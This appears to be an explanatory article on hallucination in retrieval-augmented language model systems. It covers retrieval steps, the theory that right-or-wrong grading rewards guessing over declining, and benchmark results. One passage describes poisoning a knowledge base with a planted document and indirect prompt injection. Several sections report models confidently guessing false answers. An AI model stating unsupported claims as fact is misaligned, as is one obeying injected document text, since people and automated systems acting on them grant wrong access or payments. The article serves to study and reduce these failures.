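# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented language model answers and the security risk it creates

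## How retrieval-augmented answers are produced and how they go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to answer questions with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The system first searches a collection of documents, its knowledge base, for passages relevant to the question. It then adds those passages, the retrieved text, to the model's input, and the model writes an answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. Companies now use the method for assistants that answer from internal rules, product manuals or medical literature. RAG gives a model access to private and recent documents, and readers can follow a citation back to its source.

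RAG systems still produce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims presented as fact. A hallucination about who may open a folder or where to send a payment becomes a security problem once a person or another program acts on it.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, which are short words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For an input x and an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product of the single steps:

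P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far is "Contractors may open the payroll folder with approval from". A model might, for illustration, give "their" a probability of 40 percent and "the" 25 percent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The first choice leads towards "their line manager", the second towards "the head of payroll". These are different rules, but the model chooses between them with the same computation it uses to choose between "big" and "large", and no step in that computation looks up the rule.

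The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a large body of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The knowledge it absorbs during training stops at a certain date and seldom includes a company's private rules. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval systems, connects this fixed knowledge with hallucinated facts on new or niche subjects. Retrieval is meant to supply the missing information.

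### One question through the system

In an invented example, a company's assistant answers questions about internal rules, and an employee asks it, "May a contractor open the payroll folder?" The right answer is no under the current payroll access policy, which took effect on February 1, 2026. That policy reserves the folder for members of the payroll team and contains the sentence "Contractors may not open the payroll folder." The knowledge base also holds the older version, which let contractors in with written approval from the head of payroll, because nobody removed it when the new policy came in.

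Before anyone asks a question, the system splits every document into passages, often of a few hundred words. Simple splitters cut after a fixed number of characters, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. Others cut at headings and paragraphs, or where the subject changes. Longer passages keep more context, but they are harder to match to a question and take up more of the model's input. In this example, the older policy has "Withdrawn January 31, 2026" on its cover page and the rule about contractors on page four, so after splitting, the passage with the rule has no date or notice of withdrawal.

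An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers have trained it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system converts the question in the same way and compares it with each passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, the question is (0.80, 0.60), the older payroll passage is (0.60, 0.80), the current one is (0.96, 0.28) and a passage about holidays is (−0.60, 0.80). All four vectors have length one, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The older payroll passage scores 0.96, the current one 0.94 and the holiday passage 0. The withdrawn policy ranks slightly ahead, as it might in practice if its wording ("contractors may open") were closer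 to the question, because the formula doesn't account for whether a policy is still in force.

The search returns the passages with the highest scores, perhaps the top ten or twenty. In large collections, it uses an approximate method that is faster but slightly less accurate. Vector search can also miss a passage whose relevance depends on an exact name, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the results. But Mishra and colleagues point out that a system that searches only once depends entirely on the user's first wording, which is often too vague. For example, an employee may write "payroll folder" when the document they need uses only the term "compensation share".

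Many systems add a ranking step, in which a second model compares the question with each passage more closely and reorders the list. The system then keeps the top few passages. This removes passages that merely share vocabulary with the question, but it does little about the two payroll policies, since both are highly relevant. Software can filter out withdrawn documents only if someone has recorded their status in a form it can use.

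Next the system builds the input from an instruction such as "answer only from the passages below", followed by the passages and then the question. Adding more text does not always improve the answer, because models often fail to use relevant material in the middle of a long input, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle".

The model then writes the answer by the process described above, with this whole input as x. The passages make words that agree with them more likely, but other words remain possible, and training knowledge still shapes every prediction. The instruction to use only the passages is also text in the input, and it works the same way, by shifting probabilities. If the passages lack something the answer needs, the basic design cannot stop to fetch it, which Mishra and colleagues name as a cause of hallucination.

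The last part of the process is citation. In some systems, the model generates reference markers as it writes, predicting them like any other token. In others, a separate program links each finished sentence to the passage that most resembles it. Both methods can cite a genuine passage that is on the right subject but does not support the sentence. MIT Technology Review described such a case in 2024, when Google's AI-written search summaries included the statement that "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama." The system had drawn on a chapter whose title posed the idea as a question, in a scholarly book about religion and politics.

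Newer systems replace the single search with a loop, a design known as agentic RAG. At each step the model chooses whether to search again with a new query, reason about what it has, call another tool or stop. Mishra and colleagues formalize the loop as a sequential decision problem in which a working memory M grows step by step and the final answer depends on everything in it. For the payroll question, such a system could find that two passages conflict and search for their effective dates. The loop brings a hazard of its own, however. When the model draws an intermediate conclusion c, the system adds it to memory alongside the retrieved passages:

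Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {c}

If c is wrong, every later step builds on it. The survey lists this compounding of hallucinations among the severe risks of the design.

### Truth and support

Suppose that the search returns both payroll policies and the assistant displays this answer:

> The payroll folder holds salary, tax and bank details for all staff. Members of the payroll team may open it. Every contractor signs a confidentiality agreement before starting work. A contractor who has signed the agreement may open the folder. The system logs each opening, and internal auditors review the log every month.

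| Sentence | Basis in the retrieved text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contents of the folder | Both policies list the same contents | Supported, true |
| 2. Payroll team may open it | The current policy has this rule | Supported, true |
| 3. Contractors sign an agreement | The current policy requires it | Supported, true |
| 4. A contractor who has signed may open the folder | None: the current policy bars contractors, and the older one required written approval | **Unsupported, false** |
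| 5. Logging and monthly review | The current policy describes both | Supported, true |

Eighty percent of the answer's sentences are supported, but the answer is worthless because the fourth sentence, the only one that settles whether the contractor gets in, is unsupported. That sentence is hard to spot because it refers to the agreement in the previous sentence, uses the same vocabulary and tone, and states a kind of condition that is common in real policies. An employee who relies on it will make a false grant, which means allowing a request that the rules forbid. The reverse error, a false denial, is refusing a request that the rules allow.

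In this answer the false sentence is also the unsupported one, but truth and support are separate properties. A claim is true if it fits the world, here the rules now in force. It has support if the retrieved or cited text backs it. The payroll case supplies an example of every combination:

| | Supported by the retrieved text | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Members of the payroll team may open the folder." The current policy has this rule. | "Salary records are personal data under EU law." This is correct, but it comes from training knowledge and neither policy mentions it. |
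| **False** | "Contractors may open the folder with written approval from the head of payroll." The older policy has this rule, which has lapsed. | "A contractor who has signed the agreement may open the folder." No policy has ever had this rule. |

Hallucination in the broad sense covers every cell except the top left. Narrower definitions exclude the lapsed rule, since the model reproduced its source correctly, and some exclude the remark about EU law because it is true. Published hallucination rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cells the researchers counted. A checker that compares an answer with the retrieved text measures support, so it will accept the lapsed rule. Someone who knows the company's rules but never opens the sources will accept the remark about EU law. That remark is harmless, but no retrieved document supports it, and the next unsupported claim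 may be wrong.

### Three origins of a false answer

A false claim can start with the model, as with the invented exception for contractors who have signed an agreement and the misread chapter title in Google's summary. Sometimes the model distorts a real source or joins two parts of it wrongly. A claim with no source at all, such as an invented rule, court case or web address, is a fabrication.

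An outdated document can also supply the false claim. If the assistant had answered that contractors need written approval from the head of payroll, the answer would have matched a real but withdrawn company policy word for word and cited it accurately. The fault would lie with whoever left that policy in the knowledge base, or with a search that ranked it first.

Finally, someone may plant a document where the system will retrieve it, so that the answer will be false. A contractor with editing rights on the company wiki could add a page headed "Payroll folder access: update", with a line granting standing access to everyone on a certain project. The page is recent and on the subject, and its wording can closely follow the expected question, so it may outrank both real policies. The same method works on the open web for a false customer service number. A planted document can also contain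 instructions to the model instead of false facts, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that an injection stored in a RAG system's documents affects every later session that draws on them.

When a false claim comes from an outdated or planted document, the model may have reported its source accurately. Better models and stricter checks against the retrieved text help prevent invented claims, but they can also make the model repeat errors from bad documents more consistently, because it follows all its documents more closely. To prevent those errors, a company has to control what enters the knowledge base, who can edit it and when documents are removed.

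### Why security bodies list it as a risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word "confabulation", partly because some commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes human traits to software. The 2024 generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1) applies the term when systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content", and also when outputs "diverge from the prompts or other input" or contradict earlier statements in the same context. The input to a RAG system includes the retrieved passages, so the definition covers answers that depart from those passages as well as answers that are false.

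The danger, according to NIST, is that users believe the false content, often because of its confident tone, and act on it or pass it on. Invented citations and reasoning add to this misplaced trust. The profile singles out applications that involve "consequential decision making" for monitoring, and a decision about access to payroll data is a fair example. It lists confabulation separately from information security, which covers planted text in the form of prompts injected "into data likely to be retrieved". An invented access rule and a planted one would therefore fall under separate headings, although both would give the contractor the same access to the folder.

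In 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the July 2024 text as the generative AI profile and noted that the parent framework was under revision. On December 9, NIST (2026) released for public comment a draft successor to the parent framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for super intelligence).

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, treats false answers as a vulnerability in their own right. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in the previous edition of OWASP's list for language model applications, defines the risk as "false or misleading information that appears credible" and names security breaches among the consequences. In one scenario, criminals find out which non-existent software packages coding assistants tend to recommend, then publish malicious packages under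 those names. In another, which involves no attacker, a company releases a medical chatbot that is not accurate enough, and patients who are harmed sue successfully.

In the new edition that OWASP (2026) published in August, misinformation now covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti quotes the new edition as saying that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Including workflows and agents matters for access and payments, where there may be no reader to doubt the answer.

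The misinformation entry rose from ninth place to seventh when OWASP, for the first time, combined its vote among practitioners with a record of incidents from public vulnerability databases. The record held 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. This is decent evidence that security staff underrate false answers, but weaker evidence about RAG in particular, because the record covers language model applications of every kind and the category is broad.

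Both editions recommend retrieval as a remedy. The 2025 entry lists RAG first among its countermeasures and describes the external databases as trusted and their information as verified. The new edition calls for grounding in authoritative and current sources, and for verifying claims before anything acts on them. The remedy depends largely on the sources meeting those descriptions, and a knowledge base that contains a withdrawn policy is neither current nor verified. Some errors would remain even with a perfect knowledge base. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's misinformation journal, says that retrieval can improve accuracy but that hallucinations persist because the model still produces text by predicting the next likely word.

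## The theory of why models guess instead of declining

When the retrieved text does not settle a question, an assistant can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, but models often write a plausible guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation. It gives a mathematical argument that models pick up a tendency to state falsehoods in pretraining, the first stage of training, and it argues that the usual way of grading models preserves that tendency. The four authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

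### Writing valid statements and recognizing them

The argument shows that a model fitted to training text with no false statements will still produce some. It compares writing valid statements with a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels given statements as valid or as errors. A model that writes only valid statements has in effect answered the yes-or-no question for every statement it could have written, so writing valid statements is at least as hard as labeling them.

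The result uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are their sizes. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- p is the probability distribution of the training text, which gives errors a probability of zero. p̂ is the model's own distribution.
- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of mistakes in the Is-It-Valid test. Half the test statements come from p, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model serves as the classifier: a statement counts as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
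- δ is the difference between p̂ and p in the total probability they give to statements above that cut-off. It measures how badly calibrated the model is.

For any model, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the two sides of the cut-off separately. Above it, the model gives every false statement a probability of more than 1/|E|, but the test gives it a weight of only 1/(2|E|), so the model's errors there are at least twice the classifier's. Below the cut-off, the classifier wrongly rejects some valid statements. A calibrated model gives that region about as much probability as the training text does. Valid statements can receive at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

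As a small invented case, take the birthdays of ten employees, each equally likely to come up. With 365 possible dates there are 10 true statements and 3,640 false ones, and ten statements of the "I don't know" kind bring |V| to 20. The model has learned eight of the birthdays. For the other two it has no information and spreads its probability evenly over the calendar, so each date gets 1/10 × 1/365 = 1/3,650. That is just under the cut-off of 1/3,640, and the classifier rejects all these dates, including the two true ones. Those two make up 20 percent of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. Model and training text both give 80 percent of their probability to statements above the cut-off, so δ is zero:

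err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 20/3,640 − 0 ≈ 0.195

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, very close to the bound.

If the model answered "I don't know" for the two unfamiliar employees, it would make no errors. The inequality would still hold, because the model would give a fifth of its probability to a phrase that the training text in this example never uses, raising δ to 0.2. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, which heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people wrote. Kalai and colleagues show that when δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would reduce this loss, so training tends to shrink δ.

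### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one from the others. For arbitrary facts of this kind the argument gives a more concrete bound. Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. If ten examples give one person's birthday five times, another's three times and two more once each, sr is 2/10. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share estimates how often the next example would concern somebody who has not yet appeared. With m as the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), at least 99 percent of the time

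err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version. What a model learns cannot depend on an answer it never saw, so the proof can treat the right answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The classifier therefore does no better than chance on such a question.

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of all birthday facts wrong. The formula's minimum error rate comes close to 20 percent only for very large training sets. With sr at 0.2 and δ at zero, it is 18.9 percent for a billion examples but 7.7 percent for a million.

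Country capitals appear repeatedly in training text, so the bound does not imply errors about them, and models seldom get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, which is that the model represents the material poorly, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

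### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations, and this later training could teach them to decline. But the theory holds that the field's main tests discourage declining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

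*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and declined 2.6 percent. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined 63.2 percent. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

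Training rewards can create the same incentive directly. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers mostly train the leading agentic RAG systems with a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 for anything else.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs k and abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

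c × 1 − (1 − c) × k = c(1 + k) − k

This is at least zero, the score for abstaining, when c ≥ k/(k + 1). The table shows the threshold for four penalties and the SimpleQA scores under each, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty k | Answer only if confidence is at least | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 50% | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| 4 | 80% | −286.6 | −67.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −670.6 | −171.2 |

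A penalty of about 0.08 is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. At k = 1 or higher, a program that declined every question would beat both models, though neither was told of a penalty. The next section includes a product comparison that uses k = 4, and a later section applies the threshold to payments, where k depends on the cost of a wrong transfer.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks adopt such penalties and state them in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes as a student does in an exam. (Their 2025 text pairs a threshold of 75 percent with a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

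### What carries over to retrieval

Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations but argue that it does not eliminate them. Their argument about grading applies to any language model, including one with a search tool, because right-or-wrong scoring still favors guessing when the search fails to produce a confident answer. OpenAI's web article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100 percent even with search, since some real questions have no available answer.

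The two halves of the theory apply differently depending on what the search returns. If the retrieved text contains the answer, the result about facts seen once matters little. The current payroll policy from the previous section may never have appeared in any training text, but the model has it in its input and only needs to read it correctly. It can still misread the policy or follow an outdated version, and the bounds don't predict how often. If the retrieved text lacks the answer, a company's private rule is like a birthday the model never saw in training. The model knows only what such rules usually look like, and whether it guesses depends on whether later training taught it to decline.

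Access questions also differ from birthdays in having few possible answers. "May a contractor open the payroll folder?" has one wrong answer and, counting "I don't know", two valid ones. |V|/|E| is then 2 and the general bound falls below zero, so it guarantees no errors. The supplement proves a separate bound for questions with C options, exactly one of which is acceptable, and no possibility of declining:

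err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × err_iiv

With two options and no information about which is right, the chance of error is one half, the same as tossing a coin. A program that must return either "allow" or "refuse" has that chance of error whenever it has no information about the rule. Adding a third output, such as referring the request to a person, makes these errors avoidable.

### Objections and stronger claims

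Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had no training beyond pretraining. They point out that a system that always declines makes no errors. They also describe a more useful system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

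Companies train base models further before deploying them, and this later training can break the calibration on which the bound depends. It did so for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The theory also does not predict the hallucination rate of a given product. That would require the singleton rate for the facts its users ask about, the mix of their questions, and the effect of its search and later training, and the formulas provide none of these. The grading argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but experiments are needed to show whether training leads models to adopt that strategy.

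*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls hallucination mathematically inevitable for every language model, whatever its design or training. The first proof lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the "truth" so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on. Every model therefore fails somewhere, but only against a truth constructed to contradict it. The proof does not show that a question about a payroll folder would be among the failures. A further theorem claims infinitely many failures per model. For the k-th input, its printed proof picks the model to contradict with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it again guarantees only one failure per model. Using a list that repeats every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

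Another proof by Mohsin and colleagues uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it for all programs, so any model that must say yes or no, with no option to abstain, is wrong on infinitely many programs. They also argue that a finite model cannot store unlimited arbitrary facts, and that the number of examples needed to learn such facts grows faster than the number of facts. They see limits to retrieval too, because a model can take in only so much text, and a wider search adds material that is less and less related to the answer.

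The two positions are compatible. No program can be right about everything, but it can avoid false statements by declining to answer. For an assistant that answers from a finite set of access rules, the practical issue is how many answerable questions it would have to decline to reach a low error rate.

### Tests of the remedy

The easiest remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues tried this in 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, which would be a reason not to adopt it. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested. The models also declined more often as the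 stated penalty rose, but still not often enough, and without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

Smaller models may not respond to the stakes at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75 percent, adding one line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point. A model can therefore abstain often because of the prompt's wording, without weighing risk.

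Reinforcement learning builds the penalty into training. The model tries answers, receives a reward for each and shifts towards those with higher rewards. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to k = 1. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved text, averaged over four sets of questions.

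| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Separate reward for declining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The second row supports the grading argument, since a right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. Compared with that reward, the separate reward lowered wrong answers by 29 points and right answers by 8. The model still got nearly one question in five wrong.

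The size of the reward for declining matters a great deal. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied it while training two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining r, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2. The model columns give the percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined.

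| Reward for declining | Break-even confidence | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for declining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options scored the same on average as declining, and neither model ever declined. At 0.3, Granite declined every question. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27.3 percent before training, when it was given the option to decline, to 10.3 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 65.4 to 48.0 percent. It lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. The test set had only around 100 questions, so small differences between results mean little. On open-ended mathematics, Granite so rarely answered "I don't know" that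 a reward of −0.25 for doing so left its abstention rate at zero.

*KARL* (2026) offers an explanation for collapses like Granite's. The usual training method samples several responses to one question and compares each reward with the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always earns the higher reward. Once the model abstains in every response, all rewards are equal, so it has nothing left to learn from.

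For RAG, training can also reward how a model uses the retrieved text. *GRACE* (2026) rewards a model for judging whether the passages are sufficient and for identifying the sentences that support its answer. If the passages are insufficient, the model gives its best guess from training knowledge, with a warning. That may suit general questions, but a person making an access decision would still receive an unsupported claim.

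Another approach leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second component, a selector, to decide which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared a selector with a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence, using Qwen3-14B without retrieval at thresholds of 65 and 85 percent. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector answered 30.9 percent of questions and got 14.5 percent of those wrong, while the filter answered 20.2 percent and got 23.0 percent of those wrong. The original model, told the threshold in its prompt, answered 79.4 percent and got 42.9 percent of those wrong. Compared with the original model, the selector reduced wrong answers from about 34 to 4.5 percent of all questions, but it also reduced right answers from about 45 to 26 percent. The study also tried several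 reinforcement learning variants, with inconclusive results.

The selector did worse on unfamiliar material. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, 43 percent of its answers were wrong, and it scored lower than a system that always declines. Moon found the same weakness in a confidence filter. When the filter was calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to another set of questions at a threshold of 75 percent, it also scored lower than a system that always declines. A company that wants to use such a filter would need to calibrate it on at least a few hundred of its own questions with known answers.

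## Experiments in which the retrieved text lacks the answer

### When the text contains the answer

Several benchmarks measure how often models get the answer wrong even when the supplied text contains it, a situation in which guessing should be rare. The best known is the hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and hallucination detectors. Vectara gives each model an article, with no search step, and asks for a summary of at most 20 percent of the article's length, based only on the article. The prompt also supplies a fixed sentence for declining if the text is unreadable or insufficient.

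HHEM, Vectara's own detector, then compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that do. The rate excludes articles the model declined to summarize, so the leaderboard also shows how often each model answered.

The current version dates from late 2025 and uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are simple, like news stories, and half are dense, like electronics manuals. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Rates were higher for long and complex articles. In May 2026,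 Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 12.0 percent, according to the website CodingFleet.

These rates are the share of summaries with at least one error, so a small slip counts as much as a reversal of the main point. If a summary makes ten independent claims, a rate of 12 percent per summary corresponds to an error in about 1.3 percent of claims. Longer summaries also have more chances for error.

The detector makes mistakes, so *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly at Vectara, introduced a second method, FaithJudge. FaithJudge shows a large model several summaries of an article in which people have marked the hallucinations, and asks it to judge a new summary of the same article. Its judgments agree with human judgments notably more often than those of earlier automatic methods. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination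 rates between 6.26 and 20.74 percent for a selection of models.

FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark, covers a wider range of requests about a supplied document. Judge models first reject any answer that fails to address the request, so a model cannot score well with safe but useless replies. They accept the remaining answers only if the document supports every claim. Google later added this test to a larger FACTS Leaderboard. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, reports that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time on that leaderboard. That figure also covers tests of training knowledge, web search and images, so it does not measure only how often models make unsupported claims about a supplied document.

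Both benchmarks check whether the source supports an answer, whereas OpenAI checks whether the answer is true. For the GPT-5.2 system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI used a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT questions. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in each of five areas, including law and finance. This result does not contradict Vectara's double-digit rates, because OpenAI's test uses different questions and does not count a true claim as an error when the source lacks it.

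A model that summarizes documents well won't necessarily decline to answer when a document lacks the answer. CodingFleet points out that Claude Opus 4.7 makes up more information in summaries than most of its competitors but does very well on AA-Omniscience, which tests whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge.

### Sufficient and insufficient text

A RAG system can give a wrong answer because the search missed the necessary information or because the model misused information it had. *Sufficient Context* (Joren and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers mostly at Google, separates these two causes. It calls retrieved text sufficient if the text contains everything needed for a definite answer, and insufficient if the text is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A program can apply this definition to live questions because doing so does not require knowing the right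 answer.

If the question is whether a contractor may open the payroll folder, the sentence "Contractors may not open the payroll folder" is sufficient. A passage that lists the folder's contents and adds that the payroll team may open it is relevant but insufficient, because others might also be allowed to open it. The withdrawn policy would count as sufficient on its own, since the definition does not require a rule to still apply.

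Joren and colleagues first had people label 115 pairs of questions and texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a definition of sufficient text and one example, matched those labels 93 percent of the time, so they used it to sort three much larger sets of questions. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well with sufficient text but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the text was insufficient. Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient text. Passages that were related to the question but did not answer it made the model much less likely to decline.

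Blocking every answer based on insufficient text would also remove many correct ones, because models often answer correctly from training knowledge or a partial clue. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to release. Among the released answers, the share that was correct rose by 2 to 10 percent. Blocking every answer based on insufficient text may still be better for questions about private access rules, which training knowledge seldom covers.

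### Telling the model to decline

The easiest precaution is to instruct the model to decline when the text is insufficient. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested such an instruction on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o with 50 questions. The supplied text contained an answer to ten of them. The models should have declined to answer the other 40, because the text was missing, contradictory or related to the question without answering it, or because the prompt pushed for a confident answer to an unanswerable question.

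Without the instruction, the models hallucinated on 30 to 50 percent of the 50 questions. With it, the rate fell to zero for both GPT-4o models and to 6 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two GPT-4o models also declined one of the ten answerable questions. Zero hallucinations on the 40 unanswerable questions is compatible with a true rate of about 7 percent, so the test is too small to show that the instruction is safe. On another 100 questions with no text, the GPT-4o models declined every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38. The instruction's effect depended on the model's ability to follow it, and even newer commercial products do not always comply.

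### Three commercial products and 18 missing answers

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, August 2026) compared RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They used 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of the SimpleQA test described in the previous section. For each question, they collected one web document that was supposed to contain the answer, and loaded all 1,000 into every product.

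A check then showed that 18 of the documents did not state the fact in question. The researchers kept those 18 questions as "canaries", for which the correct response is to decline. The gaps are realistic because somebody had expected each document to contain the answer. Each product was asked all 1,000 questions three times, which gives 54 unanswerable trials per product. Three judge models from different companies graded the answers without information about which product had produced them, and all three agreed on 98.9 percent of the answers.

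| System | Right | Declined | Right when it answered | Unanswerable trials answered (95% interval) | Score at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% (13.2–34.9) | 0.862 |
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% (90.2–99.7) | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% (9.0–28.7) | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | not applicable | −1.933 |

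Retrieval made the largest difference, cutting wrong answers from about 56 percent of questions to 2 or 3 percent. The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered. The Gemini product had the highest share of right answers, but it also answered in 53 of the 54 trials where the question was unanswerable, compared with 12 for OpenAI's product and 9 for CustomGPT.ai's.

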